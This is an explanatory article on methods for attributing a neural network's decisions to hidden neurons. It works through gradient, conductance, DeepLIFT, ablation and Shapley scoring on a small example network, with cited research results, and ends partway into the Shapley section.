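# Attributing a deep network's decisions to subsets of neurons: path and contribution methods and what they reveal about internal organisation

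## What it means to attribute a decision to neurons

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing units, called neurons. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the network gives useful answers, such as the name of the animal in a photograph or the next word of a sentence. Attributing one of these answers to neurons means dividing the credit for it among the units inside the network. The result can be a score for every neuron, a connected group of neurons running from input to output, or a profile of the neurons that matter for a whole class of inputs.

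Most work on attribution assigns credit to input features, such as the pixels that led a network to answer "panda". Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, list this and the study of what hidden neurons represent as separate types of explanation. Attribution to neurons combines the two by calculating credit for hidden neurons, where a single neuron may respond to something more general than a pixel, such as fur or a wheel.

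### Neurons, layers and gradients

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias) to get a sum z, and applies a fixed function to z. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function's output for a given input to the network is the neuron's activation. Neurons at the same depth form a layer, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

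Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that a filter (a small pattern of weights) slides across the image and produces an activation at every position. The map of one filter's activations is called a channel, and researchers often treat the whole channel as one unit.

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The target is the single number to be explained, usually one logit.

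The gradient of the target with respect to a neuron measures how fast the target changes as the neuron's activation changes slightly. If the gradient is 3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the target by about 0.03. Gradient methods need little computation because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every neuron. But the gradient describes only small changes around the current activation. A neuron can have a large effect on the target and still have a gradient of zero, if the target has levelled off by the time the neuron reaches its current activation.

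### An example network

A network with six hidden neurons is enough to show most of the difficulties. Its input is a single number x, and its output is y.

- First layer: a = ReLU(2x), b = ReLU(2x), c = ReLU(x)
- Second layer: s = ReLU(a + b), t = ReLU(a + b − 2), u = ReLU(c)
- Output: y = s − t + u

The input to explain is x = 1. The baseline, the reference input that stands for absence, is x = 0. At the baseline, every neuron and the output y are 0. At x = 1, y is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, so there are 3 units of output to account for. The table also gives the result of ablating each neuron, which here means setting its activation to 0 and recomputing everything after it.

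| Neuron | Activation at x = 1 | y after ablation | Drop in y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| s | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| t | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| u | 1 | 2 | 1 |

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents an earlier network of similar design, with two inputs whose joint effect saturates. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is also zero. The same thing happens to the hidden neurons a and b in the network above.

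### Being active and having an effect

Neuron t has the same activation as a and b, but it lowers the output y, which would be 5 without it. Ablating a alone leaves y unchanged. An activation shows that a neuron has responded to the input, but the effect of that response on the output depends on everything downstream.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit's contribution with two terms from neuroscience. The unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Its contribution is the composition of the two, while its activation reflects only the receptive field.

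The difference is large in real networks. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) ablated filters one at a time in an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs and recorded the drop in the winning class's logit. Over 100 images, activation had a correlation of 0.07 with that drop. In a second network, which judged whether film reviews were positive, the correlation was 0.19. The image test covered only the ten top-ranked filters per image, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. However, this is unlikely to fully explain the low result, since three gradient-based scores had correlations between 0.49 and 0.92 in the same test.

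In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) kept selected neurons instead of removing them. They kept a few of the 4,096 neurons in one layer of the image classifier VGG16 and measured how many pictures of one class the reduced network still recognised. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaw pictures. The reduced network recognised 71% with the best selection by gradient-based influence and 21% with the best selection by activation. When only about 1% of the layer was kept, the network recognised no pictures in any class they tried if the neurons were selected by activation.

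In language models too, the most active features are not always the most influential. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. On questions the model had answered correctly, deleting the ten most active features left 92% of the answers exactly right, while deleting the ten with the greatest estimated influence left 51%. Activity still partly indicates influence, because deleting the most active half of the features lowered the figure to 53%, while deleting the least active half barely changed it.

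In a more recent comparison at the level of single neurons, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) had five language models copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. It ranked neurons once by how well their activation separates such prompts from ordinary ones, and once by how much ablating them hurts the answer. The same neuron came first in both rankings in one of the five models.

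### Which neurons made the 3?

Ablating a halves the sum a + b from 4 to 2. Neuron s falls to 2 and t falls to 0, so the difference s − t is still 2 and the output y does not change. The same holds for ablating b. Ablating both lowers y to 1. The difference s − t equals a + b capped at 2, and either a or b alone is enough to reach the cap.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either throw alone would have broken it. If we test for causes by removing one at a time, we would conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. Mueller expects such cases in neural networks, where redundancy is common, but concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large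 language model, and that effects in these models are often additive.

A year later, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of something close to it in the small language model GPT-2. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, they sorted the model's connections into three types of logic gate. In an AND gate every sender is necessary, in an OR gate any one suffices, and in an ADDER gate each adds its own share. In these terms, a and b form an OR gate, while c has an ADDER's independent effect on y. Removing one connection from an OR gate in GPT-2 hardly changed the model's output. This result follows partly from how Chen and colleagues identify OR connections, so it is more informative that the model has them at all and that they mostly join components with the same function.

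Established methods give different answers about which neurons produced the 3. Ranking the first layer by activation picks out a and b. Ablating one neuron at a time picks out only c, which explains 1 unit out of 3. Ablating neurons in groups credits a and b together with 2 units, which symmetry suggests splitting equally. Searching for the smallest set of neurons that still outputs 3 keeps c and either a or b, depending on which the search reaches first. All of these answers are consistent with the table, and they differ only because each method uses a different definition of "produced".

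In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that attribute predictions to input features and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Three meanings of "path"

The literature uses the word "path" for three different things, sometimes within one paper.

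An integration path is a line of inputs from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, usually the straight line x′ + α(x − x′) with α going from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, the best-known method of this type, sums the gradients along the path. Each point on the path is a whole input, such as a darker version of a photograph, rather than a neuron. According to *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), the path determines which regions of the model's input-output behaviour enter the explanation.

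*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) defines a pathway as a union of paths, or equivalently a subnetwork, that connects the input to the output. In the example, neurons a, c, s and u form a pathway that still outputs 2 + 1 = 3 when b and t are set to 0.

An influence path is a single chain of nodes linking an input to an output. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) uses the chain rule of calculus to split the gradient of an output with respect to an input into one product for each path. The example network has five paths: x–a–s–y, x–a–t–y, x–b–s–y, x–b–t–y and x–c–u–y. In a real network, the number of paths multiplies with every layer.

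### The choices behind an attribution

Attributing a decision to neurons requires choosing a unit, a target, a baseline, a scoring rule, a cut-off and a way of merging inputs. Software often sets some of these by default.

The unit can be a neuron, a channel, a sparse autoencoder feature, or an attention head (a component of a language model that carries information from one word's position to another). If a and b are treated as one unit, ablating it lowers the output by 2, which makes it the most important unit in its layer. Kadir and colleagues found a similar case in a real model, where a detector built on a single attention head recognised the lookup prompts perfectly, scoring 1.000 on a scale where guessing earns 0.5. The best neuron inside that head, chosen by ablation, scored 0.665, no better than neurons picked at random. The drawback of coarse units is that opposite effects inside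 them cancel. Melander and colleagues sum contributions over all positions in a channel, and in the early layers of the image classifier ResNet-50 they found that channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too.

Which neurons an attribution identifies as influential depends on its target, the output quantity being explained. When Leino and colleagues explained the score for "sports car" on one photograph, the two most influential units picked out a wheel and the side of the car. When they explained the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the top unit picked out the hard roof. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of anything that raises both equally. Lu and colleagues subtract the score of the wrong verb form from that of the right one for the same reason.

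Moving the baseline can erase a neuron's credit. If the baseline is x = 0.5 instead of 0, the sum a + b is already at its ceiling of 2, and y is 2.5. The remaining rise of 0.5 comes entirely through c, so a and b receive no credit. In practice, people use black images, random noise, blurred copies or averages over the data as baselines. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the network favours no class, but they tested this only on synthetic data. Ablation also needs a reference value, and Mueller considers 0 generally unprincipled unless it is the unit's normal resting value. The average activation is a common substitute, though the network may never produce that value.

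A scoring rule then assigns each neuron a number. It may take the gradient at the input, sum gradients along an integration path, ablate neurons one at a time, or average the effect of ablating a neuron alongside every possible group of others, as Shapley values do. The rule determines whether redundant neurons share credit or get none. It also determines whether the scores have completeness, meaning that the contributions in a layer add up to the change in the target between baseline and input. In the example, the scores from single ablations are complete in the second layer, where they add up to the full change of 3 (4 − 2 + 1), but not in the first, where they add up to 1 (0 + 0 + 1).

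Scores are continuous, but a pathway either includes a neuron or excludes it, so selecting a pathway requires a cut-off. Khakzar and colleagues keep a fixed share of the neurons, for instance the top 10%. Mueller objects that such thresholds are arbitrary and turn differences of degree into a division between causes and non-causes. How much a strict cut-off loses depends on the network. Dhamdhere and colleagues could account for an image classification with 5 to 10 filters out of 5,484, but in the film-review network a relatively large number of filters mattered for every input.

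The last step is to merge results across inputs. Zhang and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one input, from semi-local ones for a group of similar inputs and global ones for the network as a whole. An average over several inputs may not describe any of them. At x = 0.25, the sum a + b is only 1, below the ceiling, and ablating a lowers the output by 0.5. At x = 1, ablating a has no effect, so the mean effect of 0.25 is wrong for both inputs. Averaging over a real class may lose little information, at least in late layers. When Leino and colleagues switched off neurons in VGG16 in order of influence, an order averaged over the class reduced the network's score almost as fast as an order computed for each image. With pixels, the averaged order did clearly worse.

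## Scoring neurons with gradients

The simplest gradient score multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the target with respect to that neuron. In the example network, this score is 0 for neurons a and b, because at x = 1 their sum is far above its ceiling of 2. Yet together they account for 2 of the 3 units of output. More elaborate gradient methods recover those 2 units by also taking gradients at inputs between the baseline and x = 1, where a and b still affect the output.

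### Four formulas

F denotes the target, x the input, x′ the baseline and hⱼ the activation of hidden neuron j. The integrals below run over α from 0 to 1, with gradients taken at the intermediate input x′ + α(x − x′).

- Gradient times activation of neuron j: hⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ, at x alone
- Internal influence of neuron j: ∫ ∂F/∂hⱼ dα
- Integrated gradient of input feature i: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα
- Conductance of neuron j: Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

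Gradient times activation estimates how far the target would fall if the neuron's activation dropped to 0, assuming the slope at x stays constant. Leino and colleagues introduced internal influence, which averages the gradient over the set of inputs being explained, such as all pictures of one class. The formula above is the version for a single integration path.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to assign credit to input features. Dhamdhere and colleagues then extended integrated gradients to define conductance, which measures how much of that credit flows through each hidden neuron.

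### Deriving conductance

If every route from input to output passes through a hidden layer, an input feature can affect the target only through that layer's neurons. By the chain rule, the feature's gradient is then a sum with one term per neuron:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Substituting this sum into the formula for integrated gradients splits feature i's credit into one share per neuron. The conductance of neuron j is the total of its shares over all input features.

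Completeness follows from the same split. The conductances of all neurons in the layer add up to the sum of the integrated gradients, ∫ Σᵢ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dα. As α grows, each feature changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the integrand is dF/dα, the rate at which the target changes along the path, and its integral is the total change, F(x) − F(x′). If skip connections carry information around the layer, the conductances of its neurons need not add up to the full change.

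Computing conductance directly from its definition is expensive, because it requires the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to their software, and they limited one test to 100 images because the computation scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. They moved the sum over input features inside the integral, where Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) is simply dhⱼ/dα, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path. This leaves:

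Conductance of neuron j = ∫ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(dhⱼ/dα) dα

This is the formula for integrated gradients with the hidden layer's activations in place of the inputs. The only difference is that the path through the hidden layer is usually curved, because it consists of the activations the layer takes on as the input moves in a straight line.

In practice, a program moves from x′ to x in n small steps. At each step, it multiplies every neuron's gradient by the change in that neuron's activation since the previous step, then sums each neuron's products over all the steps. One forward and one backward pass per step cover the whole layer, and the program doesn't need derivatives of neurons with respect to inputs.

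### Saturation in the example network

Between x = 0 and x = 0.5, the sum a + b is below 2, so neuron t is inactive and the gradient of y with respect to a is 1. Above x = 0.5, t cancels any further rise in s, and the gradient is 0. The internal influence of a is its average gradient over the path, 0.5. The activation of a rises steadily by 2, so its conductance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Neuron b has the same influence and conductance. Neuron c has a gradient of 1 throughout and rises by 1, so its conductance is also 1.

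| Neuron | Gradient times activation | Internal influence | Conductance | Drop in y after ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Saturation means the target has stopped responding to a neuron that affected it earlier on the path, as happens here with a and b. Conductance solves this by counting the earlier part of the path. However, neuron a's score of 1 is a share of the total and does not predict the effect of ablating a, which is 0.

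### Wrong signs and overshoot

Internal influence does not account for how far or in which direction a neuron's activation moves. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a network with one hidden neuron, whose activation is −x, and the network outputs that activation. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1, which has the wrong sign.

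Gradient times activation can overshoot when the input has only just crossed a threshold. For example, when the input x is 0.51, neurons a and b each have an activation of 1.02, and the target neuron t has an activation of 0.04. The gradient of t with respect to each of a and b is 1, so their scores add up to 2.04, about fifty times t's activation. Conductance counts only the rise above the threshold, so it gives each neuron 0.02. Dhamdhere and colleagues' own example of overshoot mistakenly places the input just below the threshold, where the gradient is 0 and the score is correct.

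### Redistributing the output backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT need no integral. They divide the output among the neurons of the previous layer, then divide each neuron's share the same way, layer by layer.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes relevance propagation. In a basic version, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to activation times weight. In the example, the output of 3 splits into 4 for s, −2 for t and 1 for u. Neuron s then passes 2 each to a and b, t passes −1 to each of them, and u passes 1 to c, so a, b and c all end up with 1.

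This result depends on how the rule treats the bias of −2 in neuron t. If the bias counts as another input, t passes −2 to each of a and b and +2 to the bias. The scores of a, b and c are then 0, 0 and 1, the same as with gradient times activation. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input whenever the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is.

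*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* introduces DeepLIFT, which compares every activation with its value at the baseline. Its Rescale rule replaces the gradient of a ReLU with the average slope between baseline and input. As x goes from 0 to 1, the sum entering t rises from −2 to 2 and t rises by 2, so the slope is 2/4 = 0.5. For s the slope is 1. Neuron a therefore affects y with a slope of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and since a changes by 2, its contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. DeepLIFT gives all three neurons the same scores as conductance, using a single backward pass.

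The two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because the chain rule does not generally hold for average slopes. For hidden neurons, this objection applies to the part of the network after them, since networks with different hidden layers have different neurons to score.

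DeepLIFT did well in a test by Shrikumar and colleagues on a handwritten-digit classifier. They reset the 10% of neurons furthest from their baseline activations and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 146 for DeepLIFT with its default rules and 256 for conductance. Multiplying a single gradient by the change in activation gave an error of 255, so integration brought no benefit in this network. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and conductance took 564 seconds with ten steps, although better batching would narrow the gap.

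### The Inception and sentiment experiments

The ablation tests in which activation did poorly also covered the three gradient scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues ran them on the image classifier, Inception, and on the film-review sentiment network. The table gives each score's average correlation with the effect of ablating filters one at a time. The last two columns come from a separate test on Inception, in which a simple classifier had to tell five classes apart using only the highest-scoring filters.

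| Score | Correlation with ablation, Inception | Correlation with ablation, sentiment | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation has the highest correlations, but the ablation test is biased towards it. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed one filter while all the others kept their normal activations, which measures the network's response close to the actual input. The gradient at that input estimates the same response. In the example network, ablation and gradient times activation both give 0, 0 and 1, so conductance would score lower on this test because it credits the redundant neurons a and b.

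Removing several filters together is a better test of redundancy. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance, the network's prediction changed after 3.7 removals on average. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. They did not test gradient times activation this way, though it would have been a stronger baseline.

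The classification test used four sets of five classes, with 30 images per class for training and choosing filters, and 20 for evaluation. Conductance scored 12 points higher than gradient times activation with five filters, but only 3 points higher with twenty. The test measures something slightly different from contribution, because a filter can help separate two classes even if the original network makes little use of it.

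In the sentiment network, the signs of the conductances across about 4,000 sentences showed that almost all of the 256 filters contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. Dhamdhere and colleagues also looked for filters that handle negation. They found three with high conductance for "not good" and checked which other sentences gave these filters high conductance. Many of those sentences contained negations or weakened praise, though some were errors. The filters for "not bad" were more clearly about negation.

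Internal influence has a negative correlation in this network because it doesn't account for the direction in which inputs move along the path. The network represents each word as a list of mostly negative numbers, and the baseline is all zeros, so the inputs mostly decrease along the path.

Later work confirmed that conductance can identify important neurons, though not in every layer. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, switched off neurons in the image classifier ResNet-152 in different orders. In a convolutional layer, starting with the neurons that had the highest average conductance quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while starting with the lowest preserved it better than a random order did. In the second-to-last layer the order made little difference, perhaps because importance is spread evenly across its neurons.

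Lundstrom and colleagues also restricted the sum over input features to one region of an image, to identify the neurons responsible for that region's credit. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they switched off the 1% of neurons with the highest scores for the right-hand light. The network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the credit moved to the left-hand light. When they instead switched off the 1% of neurons with the highest ordinary conductance, the credit scattered over a broad area. This is a single image, but it suggests the network could use either light.

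### Choosing the baseline, the path and the number of steps

A black baseline image causes problems when the object is dark. A black pixel does not change along the path, so it gets no attribution, even if it is part of a blackbird. Similarly, if a hidden neuron's input region contains only black pixels, its activation stays constant and its conductance is 0.

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) compared baselines for a model that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They measured the gap between the model's scores for "relevant" and "non-relevant", which should be 0 at a neutral baseline. The gap was 1 for ordinary inputs, 0.67 after replacing all words with zero vectors and 0.21 after replacing them with padding tokens. Padding only the query left it at 1. They chose full padding, which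 was the best of these baselines but still not quite neutral.

The choice of baseline sometimes makes little difference. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scored neurons in a language model against two baselines, zero and the neurons' activations on a contrasting input. Both produced the same ranking of the top 50 neurons.

Attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole straight path. Shapley values split the credit equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

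However, they argued that only path methods satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms, including completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this claim is false as stated. It relies on an economics theorem about sharing costs, which assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. These restrictions do not hold for neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no feature may receive negative credit if the target never falls as features move from baseline to input.

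The repaired theorem covers only paths on which no coordinate reverses direction. A hidden neuron's activation can rise and then fall while the input moves steadily, so the theorem does not show that conductance is the only correct score for hidden neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues claimed only that conductance was a natural extension of integrated gradients, not that it was unique.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent benchmarks have replaced conductance with two variants. One multiplies a neuron's average gradient by its total change in activation, which matches conductance if the activation changes at a steady rate. The other keeps the input fixed and moves the hidden activation from its baseline to its actual value. If only one neuron moves at a time, the integral equals the effect of resetting that neuron, so a and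 b again score 0. If the whole layer moves together, they each score 1. Two papers can therefore both report "integrated gradients" for hidden neurons even though their scores treat redundancy in opposite ways.

The integral's accuracy depends on the number of steps. In the example, a single step evaluates the gradient only at x = 1 and reproduces gradient times activation. Three steps give a and b two thirds each, for a total of 2.33 instead of 3. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off, but errors in individual scores can cancel out and go undetected.

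Placing the steps well also helps. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) describes a refinement called Integrated Decision Gradients, which takes most of its samples from the part of the path where the model's decision changes.

### How reliable are gradient scores?

Recent comparisons mostly support using gradients but differ on whether integration is worth the extra computation. Melander and colleagues integrate because they consider gradient times activation at a single point prone to noise. In *NeurFlow* (2025), integrated gradients ranked the importance of neurons better than relevance propagation and several other methods. But in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that RelP, which takes one gradient through a simplified copy of the network, did better than integrated gradients with ten steps. The two approaches can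 also agree closely, as in the study of the syntactic circuit, where they shared 44 of their top 50 neurons.

Whether a score uses a gradient seems to matter more than which gradient it uses. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) selected neurons to find groups that work together. Scores that combined activation with gradient reached 9.9% on the paper's coverage measure, compared with 2.5% to 2.7% for three scores based on activation alone.

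A stricter test compares gradient estimates with real interventions. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two slightly different inputs and copy one component's activation from one run into the other. Attribution patching estimates the result by multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation. It needs much less compute because one backward pass covers every component.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of this estimate in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and the task. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by the gradient estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

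Zhang and Wang traced the error with a Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in activation, the true effect is the gradient estimate plus ½δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where H contains the second derivatives of the target. The middle term measures how much the gradient changes with the activation. It depends on the whole network downstream and had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. Corrections based on that local curvature made the estimates far worse.

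A gradient estimate may be inaccurate when the middle term is large relative to it, and computing this ratio takes only one extra backward pass. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a cut-off of 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

Adding the middle term to the estimate removed 72% to 90% of the error for attention heads, but only 2% to 7% for neurons measured after their activation function. Zhang and Wang attribute the small reduction for these neurons to the target responding almost linearly to them, which would make the plain gradient a reasonable guide.

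Integrating along the change in activation reduced the error from 18% to 3% on one GPT-2 task, but only from 69% to 64% on factual recall in Pythia. The integral should converge to the true effect as the number of steps grows, so something other than smooth curvature probably causes much of the remaining error on factual recall.

Gradient estimates that are accurate in one model may be inaccurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects of real patching. In π0.5, the estimates were too small in later layers for most changes to the instruction. For changes of direction, the gradient predicted the largest positive effect of all, but real patching had a negative effect.

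## Scoring neurons by removing them, alone and in groups

Gradient scores estimate how the target would respond if a neuron's activation changed. Ablation replaces the activation with another value and measures the response. This needs no gradient, so the target can be anything measurable, including accuracy over thousands of images. However, each neuron requires an extra run of the network, and the result depends on the replacement value.

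### What to put in the neuron's place

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it is arbitrary. If a neuron's activation normally stays near 5, later layers have never received a 0 from it. Common alternatives are the neuron's mean activation and its activation on one other input, which is called resampling. Both keep the network closer to its usual activations, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they remove only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is an English sentence, a neuron that signals "English" has the same value on all of them, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing.

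In the example network, the replacement value determines whether a and b appear to matter. The table gives the drop in y at x = 1. The mean is taken over inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Replacement value | Removing a | Removing a and b | Removing c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Activation at x = 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both a and b have a mean activation of 1, so mean replacement makes their sum 2, just enough to reach the ceiling. If a and b instead take their activations from another input, resampled from the same range, y falls when that input is below 0.5, and the average drop is 0.5. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that the results differ because mean replacement averages the activations, while resampling averages the effects.

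Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a neuron's activation can hurt performance. It deletes what the neuron conveyed about the input, which is the effect ablation is meant to measure. It can also insert false information ("spoofing"), so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms performance least. They tested this on GPT-2, using sentences that the model must complete by choosing the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. The best constant can't do worse than the others by definition, but the size of the gap suggests that much of what ordinary ablation measures is spoofing.

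Zero and mean ablation sometimes give nearly the same results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in accuracy from the two methods in several language models. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models whose mean activations are close to 0, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often further from 0. Checking the mean activations first is an easy way to find out whether zero is a reasonable choice.

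### When one removal is not enough

Neuron *a* gets no credit when it is removed alone, whichever replacement value in the table is used. Real networks have the same problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup attention heads in GPT-2, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, ranking heads by single ablations scored 0.603 with zero as the replacement value and 0.753 with the mean. Ranking them by their effect after other heads had been removed scored at least 0.941 with every replacement value.

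*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* found similar redundancy among six neurons involved in using "an" before a vowel. It measured the change in the model's predictions as KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions don't change. Removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing one pair raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20. But removing a single neuron from a group that copies text from the prompt raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so not every group is redundant.

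Single removals can also give contradictory results. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a small network that had learned to play Space Invaders and averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections had little effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. A plausible reason is that without this connection, neuron 0 keeps sending signals, but the wrong ones, which harm performance more than no signals would.

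*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what single removals miss. The effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of removing each member alone, plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger subset of the group. For a and b in the example, this is 0 + 0 + 2, so the whole effect comes from their interaction.

Interactions can be negative too. On the two-names task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated attention heads in GPT-2 by replacing their activations with those from prompts containing other names, then measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. Ablating the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for the task lowered the gap by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are intact, but push the output towards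 the wrong name once those 26 are ablated.

The scores change again if we start with the neurons removed and restore one. In the example, when a, b and c are all at 0, restoring a raises y by 2, although removing a from the intact network leaves y unchanged. One GPT-2 head showed nearly the same pattern. Restoring it in a run on the altered prompt increased the gap by 2.575, while removing it from the normal run reduced the gap by 0.294.

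### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages over both of these situations and every one in between. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a team of players earns together. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, brought it to the study of networks. The players are neurons, and a coalition S is a set of neurons left intact while the others are ablated. V(S) is the target, or some measure of performance, for that reduced network. With n neurons in the full set N, the Shapley value of neuron i is

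φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such coalitions with the same size as S. The formula therefore averages the neuron's effect within each coalition size, then across sizes.

For the first layer of the example, with zero replacement, the values of the coalitions are:

| Intact neurons | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
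| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

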